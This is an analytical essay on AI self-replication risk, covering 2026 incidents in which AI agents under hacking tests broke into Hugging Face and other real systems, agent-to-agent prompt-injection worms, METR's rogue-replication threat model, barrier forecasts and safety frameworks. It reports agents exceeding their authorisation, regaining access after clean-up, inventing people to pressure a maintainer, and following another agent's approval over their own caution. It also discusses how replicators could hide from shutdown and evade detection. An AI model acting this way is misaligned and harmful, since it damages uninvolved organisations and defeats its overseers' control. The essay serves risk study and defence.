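The largest case involved Hugging Face, the site that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model when the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, gained administrator-level access to a group of linked servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of those actions failed.

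OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software that the model Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

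The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agents tested by | Time before anyone noticed | What stopped the activity | Copying of model weights |
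|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About two days at Hugging Face; 11 days at OpenAI after the agents regained internet access | Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials; OpenAI later stopped the tests | OpenAI's summary mentions none |
| Anthropic | At least 12 weeks for the earliest activity | The runs ended, or the model stopped; a software registry removed the published package | Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out |
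| AISI | Up to three days | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert; the maintainer refused the code | AISI's account mentions none |

### Noticing the agents, and acting on it

Hugging Face, a technology company with security staff and AI-assisted detection, was the quickest victim to respond, and it still took about two days. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July and lost access on Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

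OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the test responsible but advised that it did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and cleaned up. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. Better detection alone would not have fixed the failure to act, because the responders on 27 June already knew which test was responsible.

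Clean-up was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access at OpenAI using material that earlier agents had left behind. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work using the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The Toronto researchers had also missed one copy when they tried to stop their worm. OpenAI owned the models, the servers and the records, so it had far more control than anyone would have over a replicator on strangers' computers.

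OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning its models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its public product's harness and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for. They are still good reasons to think that a developer can do much more than OpenAI did in July, as long as it runs the model itself.

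The organisations that Anthropic's models entered did worse than Hugging Face. Anthropic managed to contact two of them before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had used only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic found the activity only because it went looking for it.

Two of the successful defences did not depend on knowing that an AI was involved. The registry's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, though 15 systems had already run it. In the institute's case, the maintainer rejected a suspicious code change, as maintainers do with suspicious changes from people. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

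### How far the cases bear on replication

The agents in these cases reached real machines and gained the ability to run code on them, which are the first two steps of the replication chain. Because the victims were working companies, this partly answers the objection that the laboratory targets were too easy to attack. But nobody reported an agent installing a model on a victim's machine and leaving it to spread from there. The models ran where the testers ran them, and the agents stopped when the tests ended.

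The evidence that no model weights were copied out is uneven. Anthropic says explicitly that Claude did not copy itself out, while the other two accounts do not mention any such copying. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that a finding of no evidence covers only what investigators examined. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights afterwards.

The agents also had far more computing power than most replicators would. If each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face took 500 tokens of reasoning, the total would be 8.8 million tokens. One copy of Gemma split across Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes would need more than eight months to generate that many. Thousands of failed actions delayed the agents little because they ran on datacenter hardware.

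These cases are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The testers had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, therefore can't be applied to ordinary use. The AI Security Institute adds that most of the 19 actions it reported came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and that errors in setting up some of its tasks pushed agents to look beyond them.

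The organisations that ran the tests also wrote the accounts. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute said they were also arranging reviews with METR. Anthropic's case came to light only through a review prompted by another organisation's incident, so other developers may have similar cases they haven't looked for.

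### Replicators that leave the weights behind

Neither model size nor slow reasoning on cheap devices limits a replicator that uses a hosted model. The 50 KB of text that defines an OpenClaw agent takes 0.04 seconds to send over a 10 Mbit/s line. An upload cap of 10 GB a day, which could delay the theft of a large model for weeks, would let out 200,000 such agents every day.

Such an agent still needs a server, money and a company willing to run its model. The forum post that drew attention to these agents in early 2026 argued that the best models could already easily copy the files and start the new agent, and that money was the harder part. Some hosting companies offer small servers free, but using a capable model usually costs money per token.

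Money limits spread in a way that the formula R = b/d doesn't show. An agent that starts with $30, spends $3 a day on its server and model, and earns nothing will last ten days. If it splits the money with a copy, each lasts five days, so the $30 still pays for ten days of running time in total, however many copies share it. A population can grow for long only if its members earn more than they spend or use accounts that somebody else pays for.

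Account requirements are also an obstacle, but some services are stricter than others. Mythos 5 needed an email address before it could publish its package. It couldn't get a phone number to register with, and several attempts to find the money for one failed. According to Anthropic, it then found a free email service that let it sign up. The stricter services stopped the agent, but it needed only one service that would accept it.

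The forum post also argued that evolution would make the problem worse. Copies that are better at spreading would leave more descendants, and an agent made of text can change itself easily. But selection needs a population that lasts. If R is below 1, most lines die out before improvements can build up, so evolution is more likely to strengthen a growing outbreak than to start one. The post accepted that the underlying model limits the agents' abilities, that many of their attempts to earn money fail, and that it was hard to separate real achievements from hype. It compared such agents to computer viruses and called them a smaller danger than models that copy their own weights.

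Its stronger point is that runaway agents are hard to detect. A server running one of these agents looks like any other small web service that sends requests to an AI company. The company sees every request, but it has to tell a runaway agent from one running normally while its owner sleeps. In early 2026, OpenClaw's code had about 51,000 forks, or copies made by other developers, so a company that blocked everything resembling OpenClaw would mostly block customers.

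### Moving to another provider

OpenAI halted its own agents in July by stopping the tests. A provider could similarly halt every copy that relies on its model, and the copies could continue only by switching to another model.

Hugging Face's response to the attack showed how quickly a user can switch models. Its staff first sent the agents' commands to leading commercial models for analysis, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and, with AI agents doing the analysis, finished in hours what they said would usually take days. An agent cut off by a commercial provider could also switch to GLM-5.2, which can direct a replication chain.

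The comparison favours the agent, since Hugging Face already had the staff and servers to run such a large model. A 50 KB agent would have to find a company that rents out access to GLM-5.2 and pay for it, and it would lose whatever advantage the closed model had. But it needs only one company to accept it. If 20 companies offer a good enough model and each would refuse the agent 95% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), assuming they decide independently. Sharing information about abusive accounts would lower that chance, because one company's refusal could lead the others to refuse too.

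Cutting off an agent's access to a model therefore works only if every provider it could use cooperates, and this has become harder to achieve. When only one or two companies had models good enough to run a long task, their cooperation was sufficient. Once a good enough model is published, every company that hosts it has to cooperate, including those in countries with no reason to. Even if they all did, an agent that can get into a server with enough GPUs could run the model itself and become a weight-carrying replicator.

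### Worms that spread from agent to agent

Some worms would not need to rent anything, because they would take over agents that other people have already set up and paid for. Agents act on what they read, so text that gets an agent to pass it on can spread without copying any software. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm that moved between AI email assistants in a test environment.

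Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, extended the idea to agents that run continuously and keep files of notes and tasks. They tested three widely used open-source frameworks, unnamed because the developers were still fixing the problem, and identified 31 kinds of stored file or record through which outside text could later influence an agent. After the researchers introduced the text once, it passed through three hops between agents built on different frameworks without further human action. The makers of earlier worms of this kind had to tailor them to each platform.

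The agents used only permissions their owners had given them, so ordinary access controls did not stop the spread. The text also survived when an agent summarised or reworded it before passing it on, so a filter that looks for known wording, as older antivirus software did, would miss many copies.

All of this took place in controlled testbeds. Zha and Wang give only "high" or "lower" for how often agents obeyed the text, depending on where it entered the agent's instructions, and leave detailed measurements to a later version. Three hops show that the chain can continue, but they don't give a birth rate. Such a worm also can't reach a machine that has no agent, or spread from an agent that never exchanges messages with others.

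The July incidents add some evidence that agents can be influenced this way even when nobody has designed an attack. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted its approval. Other agents refused to take part. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

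Cutting off an infected agent also cuts off its owner, who is a victim and a paying customer. But the company that runs the model sees the text arriving at many customers' agents, so it has a better view of the outbreak than any single owner and could warn customers or block certain actions for everyone at once.

Zha and Wang also propose a defence that tracks which stored text came from an untrusted source and stops an agent that reads such text from taking risky actions. They prove that no worm of this kind can complete its cycle while the rules hold, and report that the defence blocked every chain they had demonstrated. This removes one of Cohen's three conditions for unlimited spread, that the recipient can treat information as a program. The protection works only if the software labels every source correctly and owners leave it switched on. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work can continue,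 but an assistant that is not allowed to act on a stranger's email is less useful to an owner who wants it to answer strangers' emails, which gives that owner a reason to relax the rules.

### Why the slowest defenders matter most

Removal times in the incidents ranged from an hour to at least 12 weeks, and R, the number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, depends on the average. In the Toronto network, each copy made about a quarter of a new copy per day. If every owner removed copies within two days, as Hugging Face did, R would be at most 0.5 and the worm would die out. If one owner in ten took 60 days and the rest took two, the average life of a copy would rise to 7.8 days and R to almost 2.

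Faster removal by the good defenders hardly helps in this example. Even if nine owners in ten removed copies instantly, R would still be 1.5. If the slowest tenth cut their removal time from 60 days to ten, R would fall to 0.7. These numbers assume that the worm is equally likely to reach any owner. A real replicator would probably end up mostly on neglected machines, which makes the slow group matter even more.

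Defender practice is therefore a real barrier, and it works well wherever someone watches for intruders and has the authority to act on a warning. In June, OpenAI had people watching, but they lacked that authority. The owners of the systems that Anthropic's models entered seem to have lacked both, and most owners of household devices certainly do.

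## How fast each barrier is moving

A temporary barrier depends on a quantity that changes, so a forecast has to estimate when it will have changed enough to remove the barrier. The barrier can be written as the ratio of what a replicator needs to what it can get, and it holds while that ratio is above 1. For example, GLM-5.2 needs 372 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, and the better TV boxes have 4 GB, so the ratio is 93.

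If the need halves every N months and the supply doubles every M months, the ratio falls to 1 after

time = log₂(ratio) / (1/N + 1/M)

Here log₂(ratio) is the number of halvings required, about 6.5 for a ratio of 93. The formula assumes that both rates stay steady, which is usually the weakest part of such a forecast. It also gives a date for only one barrier, and a replicator has to get past all of them.

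### The size that a given ability needs

In *Densing law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability developers fit into each weight. For each open-weight model, they estimated how many weights a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, then divided that by the model's actual number of weights. The highest ratio doubled about every 3.5 months, so the size needed for a given score halved just as often. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 provides a rough check. The smallest model to score above 60% on a well-known knowledge test had 540 billion weights in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction, or a halving every 3.4 months.

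In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months. This is slower progress, but on a different measure.

Qwen3.5-122B, released in February 2026, made working copies of itself in Palisade's tests. Fitting the same ability into 9 billion weights, small enough for many ordinary computers, would mean shrinking the model by a factor of 122/9, or 13.6, which takes 3.8 halvings.

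| Size needed halves every | Time to fit into 9 billion weights | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 13 months | Spring 2027 |
| 8 months | 30 months | Late summer 2028 |
| 16 months | 60 months | Early 2031 |

The last row is included because model size shrinks more slowly than training compute. Developers who want the most from a fixed amount of compute usually increase model size and training text in proportion, so compute grows with the square of model size. Halving the compute therefore shrinks the model by only about 30%, and its size halves every 16 months.

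Only the 3.5-month figure measures size directly, but it comes from benchmarks made up mostly of short tasks. Li found that newer models know no more facts than older ones of the same size, and Qwen3 30B lost more than the multiplication rule predicts when tasks got longer. Both findings suggest a slower rate for replication. Palisade's tests suggest a faster one, since a 27-billion-weight model one release newer than Qwen3.5-122B made working copies more often. The two ran in different harnesses, though, so some of that gain may not have come from the weights.

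### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A replicator that carries its own weights normally has to use a model that anyone can download, so it also matters how long such models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. The lag was about six months overall and four months in hacking.

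In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated a different average lag, about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Part of the difference may arise because answers to public tests can leak into training data. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87% on a public set of software problems, but they scored 42% and 61%, respectively, on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. CAISI noted that GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on the private test than the older Opus 4.6, although GLM-5.2's developer had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

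A model that matches one from four months earlier can still be far behind the best. In a test of building attacks on a web browser's code engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The release of a strong open-weight model also removes a protection unrelated to ability. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that attackers who used hosted models had to accept that the provider logged their activity, so investigators could later learn their methods and targets. Nobody keeps such a log when the model runs on the attacker's own machines, and the same is true for a replicator. This change came in one day, with one release, so no trend line would have predicted it.

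The lag could also grow. Some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation. *Anthropic警告小型AI年底前或能自我复制 扩散风险升高*, in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, reports Anthropic's statement that new protections had cut the reasoning data competitors extract this way by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much open-weight developers depended on that data. If they depended on it heavily, the lag should grow over the next few releases.

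### Memory in cheap devices

Device memory grows slowly, and in 2026 it may have shrunk. Manufacturers had shifted production towards memory for AI datacenters, and ordinary memory became scarce. At the start of the year, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that the contract price of ordinary memory would rise by more than half in one quarter. It also expected the cheapest smartphones to return to 4 GB.

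This shortage gives defenders little extra time if models keep shrinking quickly. If the size needed halves every 3.5 months and device memory doubles every five years, the ratio of 93 between GLM-5.2 and a TV box would reach 1 after 21.6 months. If device memory stopped growing, it would take 22.9 months. Even if every new box had half the memory of the old ones, that would add only 3.5 months, and the old boxes would still be in use. Memory matters more if models shrink slowly. With a halving time of 8 months, the same halt in memory growth would delay a replicator by about half a year.

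According to TechRadar, Anthropic thinks newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment would be attractive targets because they have built-in chips for running small models. Such a chip could reduce the slowness that limited the TV boxes, if the device also had enough memory.

### Finding and fixing flaws

For access to machines, the ratio compares how quickly usable flaws appear with how quickly owners close them. In the patching records that Qualys contributed to Verizon, the number of flaws to close grew almost eightfold in four years, doubling about every 16 months, while the median time to close one did not improve.

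AI now speeds up both the search for security flaws and their repair. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says Mythos Preview can find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people had believed to be highly secure. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated security systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task.

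A patch protects nobody until the owner installs it, and AI has so far helped less with that step. Closed models give defenders a head start. If open-weight models trail by four months in cyber, software makers with access to the best closed model have about four months to fix the flaws it finds before anyone can download an equally good one. That is plenty of time for an organisation that takes the median 43 days to complete a full fix, but most listed flaws did not get a full fix in 2025. The head start also doesn't help devices that are no longer supported, such as some TV boxes.

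Well-run networks may become harder to enter each year while neglected devices become easier to enter, and an average across both would hide this difference.

### Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman project that by the end of 2026, small models will match GLM-5.2's ability to complete the simplified replication test if they keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators built on small models "may be possible soon after". Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved and extended the trend (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). They call the result a rough estimate (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

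Two published rates disagree. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many weights as a 30-billion-weight model, so getting down to that size takes 4.6 halvings. At 3.5 months each, that would take 16 months from GLM-5.2's release, until about October 2027. To finish by the end of 2026, the size needed would have to halve about every six weeks.

The lag between frontier models and small ones also supports the projection. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a frontier model from December 2025, so a model that fits on such a card should reach the same level between June and December 2026. Epoch warned that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be longer. Small models could therefore plausibly match GLM-5.2's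 benchmark scores by the end of 2026, but will probably take longer to match its performance on long tasks.

The steady-rate assumption is also weak because steady gains in the separate steps do not produce a steady gain in the whole chain. If replication takes ten steps and the failure rate at each step halves at regular intervals, the chance of completing all ten does not rise at a steady rate.

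| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 12.5% | 26% |
| 6.25% | 52% |

Tests of only the whole chain would show almost no progress in the first interval and then rapid progress. This supports Zhou and Freeman's warning, since models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the steps. It also means that a small error in the estimated failure rate moves the predicted date by many months.

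Anthropic's projection of when small models will match GLM-5.2 also treats that model's result as a fixed standard, but the standard depends on the harness and the targets. By May 2026, before Anthropic published the projection, a 27-billion-weight model had completed a chain of three copies in Palisade's test across four countries, which used rented servers with GPUs and planted flaws. In Anthropic's October test, which used emulated Android devices, no model of that size completed the sequence.

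In the weeks after publication, the study prompted more argument than measurement. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread and that the target machines required no login. According to Nolan, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from others, including the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

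Kurtzer's points are fair as criticism of the headline, and Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of it. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the objections concern what the October test demonstrated. The projection depends on how fast small models improve, which only new runs with new small models can settle.

### METR's threat model of 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined what a population of replicating agents could become. They assumed the agents were already outside anyone's control, for instance because someone had stolen or released the weights. They looked for an obstacle that would reliably keep the population small and found no decisive one.

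The post estimates that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's executive or supplier. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per datacenter GPU, $200 million would pay for about 11,000 GPUs running all year. The agents could not legally buy hardware in their own name, but the post suggests that they could use shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. The agent population might then reach the equivalent of millions of human workers, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki.

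To resist shutdown, the agents would spread their hardware over many hidden sites and use well-known methods of staying anonymous. METR consulted specialists and concluded that agents doing this competently could probably hide most of the sites. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut the hidden clusters down.

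METR nevertheless decided to concentrate on more general abilities, such as working autonomously and adapting to new situations, rather than prioritize a test threshold for rogue replication. There is a good argument for that order. An agent needs a great deal of general ability to run a profitable fraud, buy hardware through a front company and hide from the police, so a test for general ability should give a warning first.

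Several of the premises have since changed:

- The agents no longer need stolen weights, because GLM-5.2 can direct a replication chain and anyone can download it.
- They may not need money. The Toronto worm took over the machines it ran on, so the checks that banks and cloud companies make did not apply to it.
- They may need less general ability than METR supposed. Much of the Toronto worm's skill lay in its harness, and its model fitted on one GPU.
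- Agents have now entered real companies' systems without permission, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. In 2024 that step was hypothetical.

The first three weaken the argument for testing in that order. General tests concentrate on the strongest new models, but the first system to replicate itself might be a modest open-weight model in a specialised harness, which no developer would flag as exceptionally capable. In that case, a threshold for general autonomy would give no warning.

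Other parts of METR's model have held up less well as a description of the near future. Nobody has reported agents earning a steady income from fraud on their own account. A population on hijacked household devices would also have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman's hypothetical botnet of two million devices would equal at most about 40 datacenter GPUs, nearly 300 times fewer than the 11,000 in the calculation above. Replication has become easier, but only in a much weaker form than METR described. To reach the form METR described, agents would still have to capture or buy good hardware.

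### Whether shutdown would become impossible

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, warned in Futurism's report that soon no one may be able to shut down a rogue AI. It could take its own weights and install itself on thousands of machines. Palisade's results lend this some support, because newer models were much better at installing copies than earlier ones. Defenders would also need to find every copy, because any they missed could start spreading again.

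The security researchers who disagree mostly accept the laboratory results. Jamieson O'Reilly expects monitoring to catch the large transfers these models require. Ciaran Martin regarded the October study as partly vendor exaggeration. On this view, an AI worm is another kind of malware, and companies and governments will respond with patches, filters and seizures, as they did to earlier kinds.

According to TechRadar, Anthropic says that a replicator must choose between spreading quickly and staying hidden, which helps defenders. Multi-gigabyte files arriving at newly infected devices, and unusual traffic between them, leave a visible pattern. If each copy sends no more than 1 GB a day to avoid notice, a 13 GB model takes 13 days to send and a 4.5 GB model takes 4.5 days. If copies last 5.5 days on average, as Mirai's record suggests they would where providers quarantine infected customers,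 R is at most 0.4 for the larger model and 1.2 for the smaller. The sending limit alone would therefore stop the larger model from spreading and nearly stop the smaller one. But this protection disappears if new machines download the model from a public site.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "shut down". Removing the last copy is extremely hard, as Ladish argues, and Conficker still ran on nearly a million computers six years after its release. But those machines did little harm, which supports his critics' view that it is far easier to keep a population small, slow and cut off from useful hardware. An AI replicator would be a harder test of containment than Conficker, which could not change once its operators had gone. Copies that can rewrite their own methods might turn a harmless remnant into a growing outbreak.

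The disagreement therefore depends on whether the remnant could improve itself faster than defenders adapt to it. No experiment has measured this. The Toronto worm's copies shared what they learned about the network, and the small models in Anthropic's set-up test did better with notes from earlier generations, so some improvement is possible without human help. In both cases the gain came from knowing more about particular machines, a much smaller achievement than inventing a new way to evade a determined opponent. Ladish's timing also depends on closed models copying out their own weights, which the agents in Palisade's study did not attempt.

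Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects neither attackers nor defenders to win outright. In his newsletter's discussion of the Toronto worm, he describes the future internet as "a complex ecology full of attacker and defender AI agents". Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Cybernews, similarly advise people to harden systems against replicators and prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

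### How safety frameworks rank replication

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model has them. Replication was prominent in the first of these frameworks but has since become less prominent in several.

OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 counted a model as a critical risk if it could survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal human instruction, and OpenAI's policy was to stop developing a model that stayed at that level. The April 2025 revision moved autonomous replication and adaptation to its research categories, which cover areas that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking. Research categories lack the thresholds that trigger safeguards in tracked categories such as cybersecurity.

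Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that level and added levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs of autonomous replication as one trigger for stricter security. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would be assessed further but would not automatically get stronger safeguards. The commentary site Live in the Future claims that version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped replication entirely. This claim should be treated with caution, because the site also claims that Palisade then proved Anthropic's own model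 could replicate, although Opus had installed a different developer's model.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), still lists self-replication among seven critical risks, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyber offence. For each risk, the laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the threshold for intolerable risk. It placed most models below the yellow line for self-replication and a few reasoning models above it, but none above the red line.

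The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has no separate risk category for replication. The relevant category is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, including working autonomously. The report came out in February 2026, before both laboratory networks and the summer's incidents. Black, Stickland and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from RepliBench in 2025, finding that models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

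Demoting replication is defensible for closed models, because a model strong enough to break out and spread would probably also cross a threshold for hacking or AI research, which would trigger safeguards. But a framework binds only the company that adopts it, and safeguards such as monitoring work only while that company runs the model. For an open-weight model, a replication test is useful only before release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, safeguards and general ability three weeks after its weights were released, and the published results include no replication test.

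### Signs that a barrier is moving

Tracking these barriers requires repeating the same tests from year to year. Existing experiments provide some starting values. Clark multiplies the Toronto worm's success rates at finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying itself to get about 37% for a full attack, and suggests using the same test on future open-weight models. Upgrading the model and the harness separately would show how much each contributes.

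More trials would also help. GLM-5.2 reached every device in four of five trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. If a small model succeeded in two of five, those trials would not show whether it was far worse than GLM-5.2 or no worse at all.

| Barrier | It is weakening if | It is strengthening if |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A model with 30 billion weights or fewer completes Zhou and Freeman's sequence with no larger model directing it | Small models gain on benchmarks but still fail the sequence |
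| Open-weight lag | The lag in CAISI's cyber tests falls below four months | The lag grows after the limits on distillation |
| Device speed | A split model sets up a new copy in hours and not days | Owners replace old boxes with ones that accept no outside connections |
| Known flaws | Organisations take longer than 43 days to fix listed flaws | They fix well over 26% of listed flaws completely |
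| Model hosts | An account that one host bans soon reappears at another | Hosts share bans, and banned agents stop within a day |
| Removal | Infected household devices stay online for months | More internet providers quarantine infected customers, and infections last less than a week |

Some of these signs are already public. CAISI publishes its comparisons, and Verizon reports patching figures each year. AISI has tracked performance on simplified replication tasks starting with models from 2023, but its published results end with models from 2025.

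Removal has the poorest data, although R depends on it as much as on the birth rate. Internet providers could supply the missing number, because they can see when a device on their network starts and stops behaving like part of a botnet. If they reported the time between the two separately for customers they notified, quarantined and left alone, it would give d for devices that nobody maintains.
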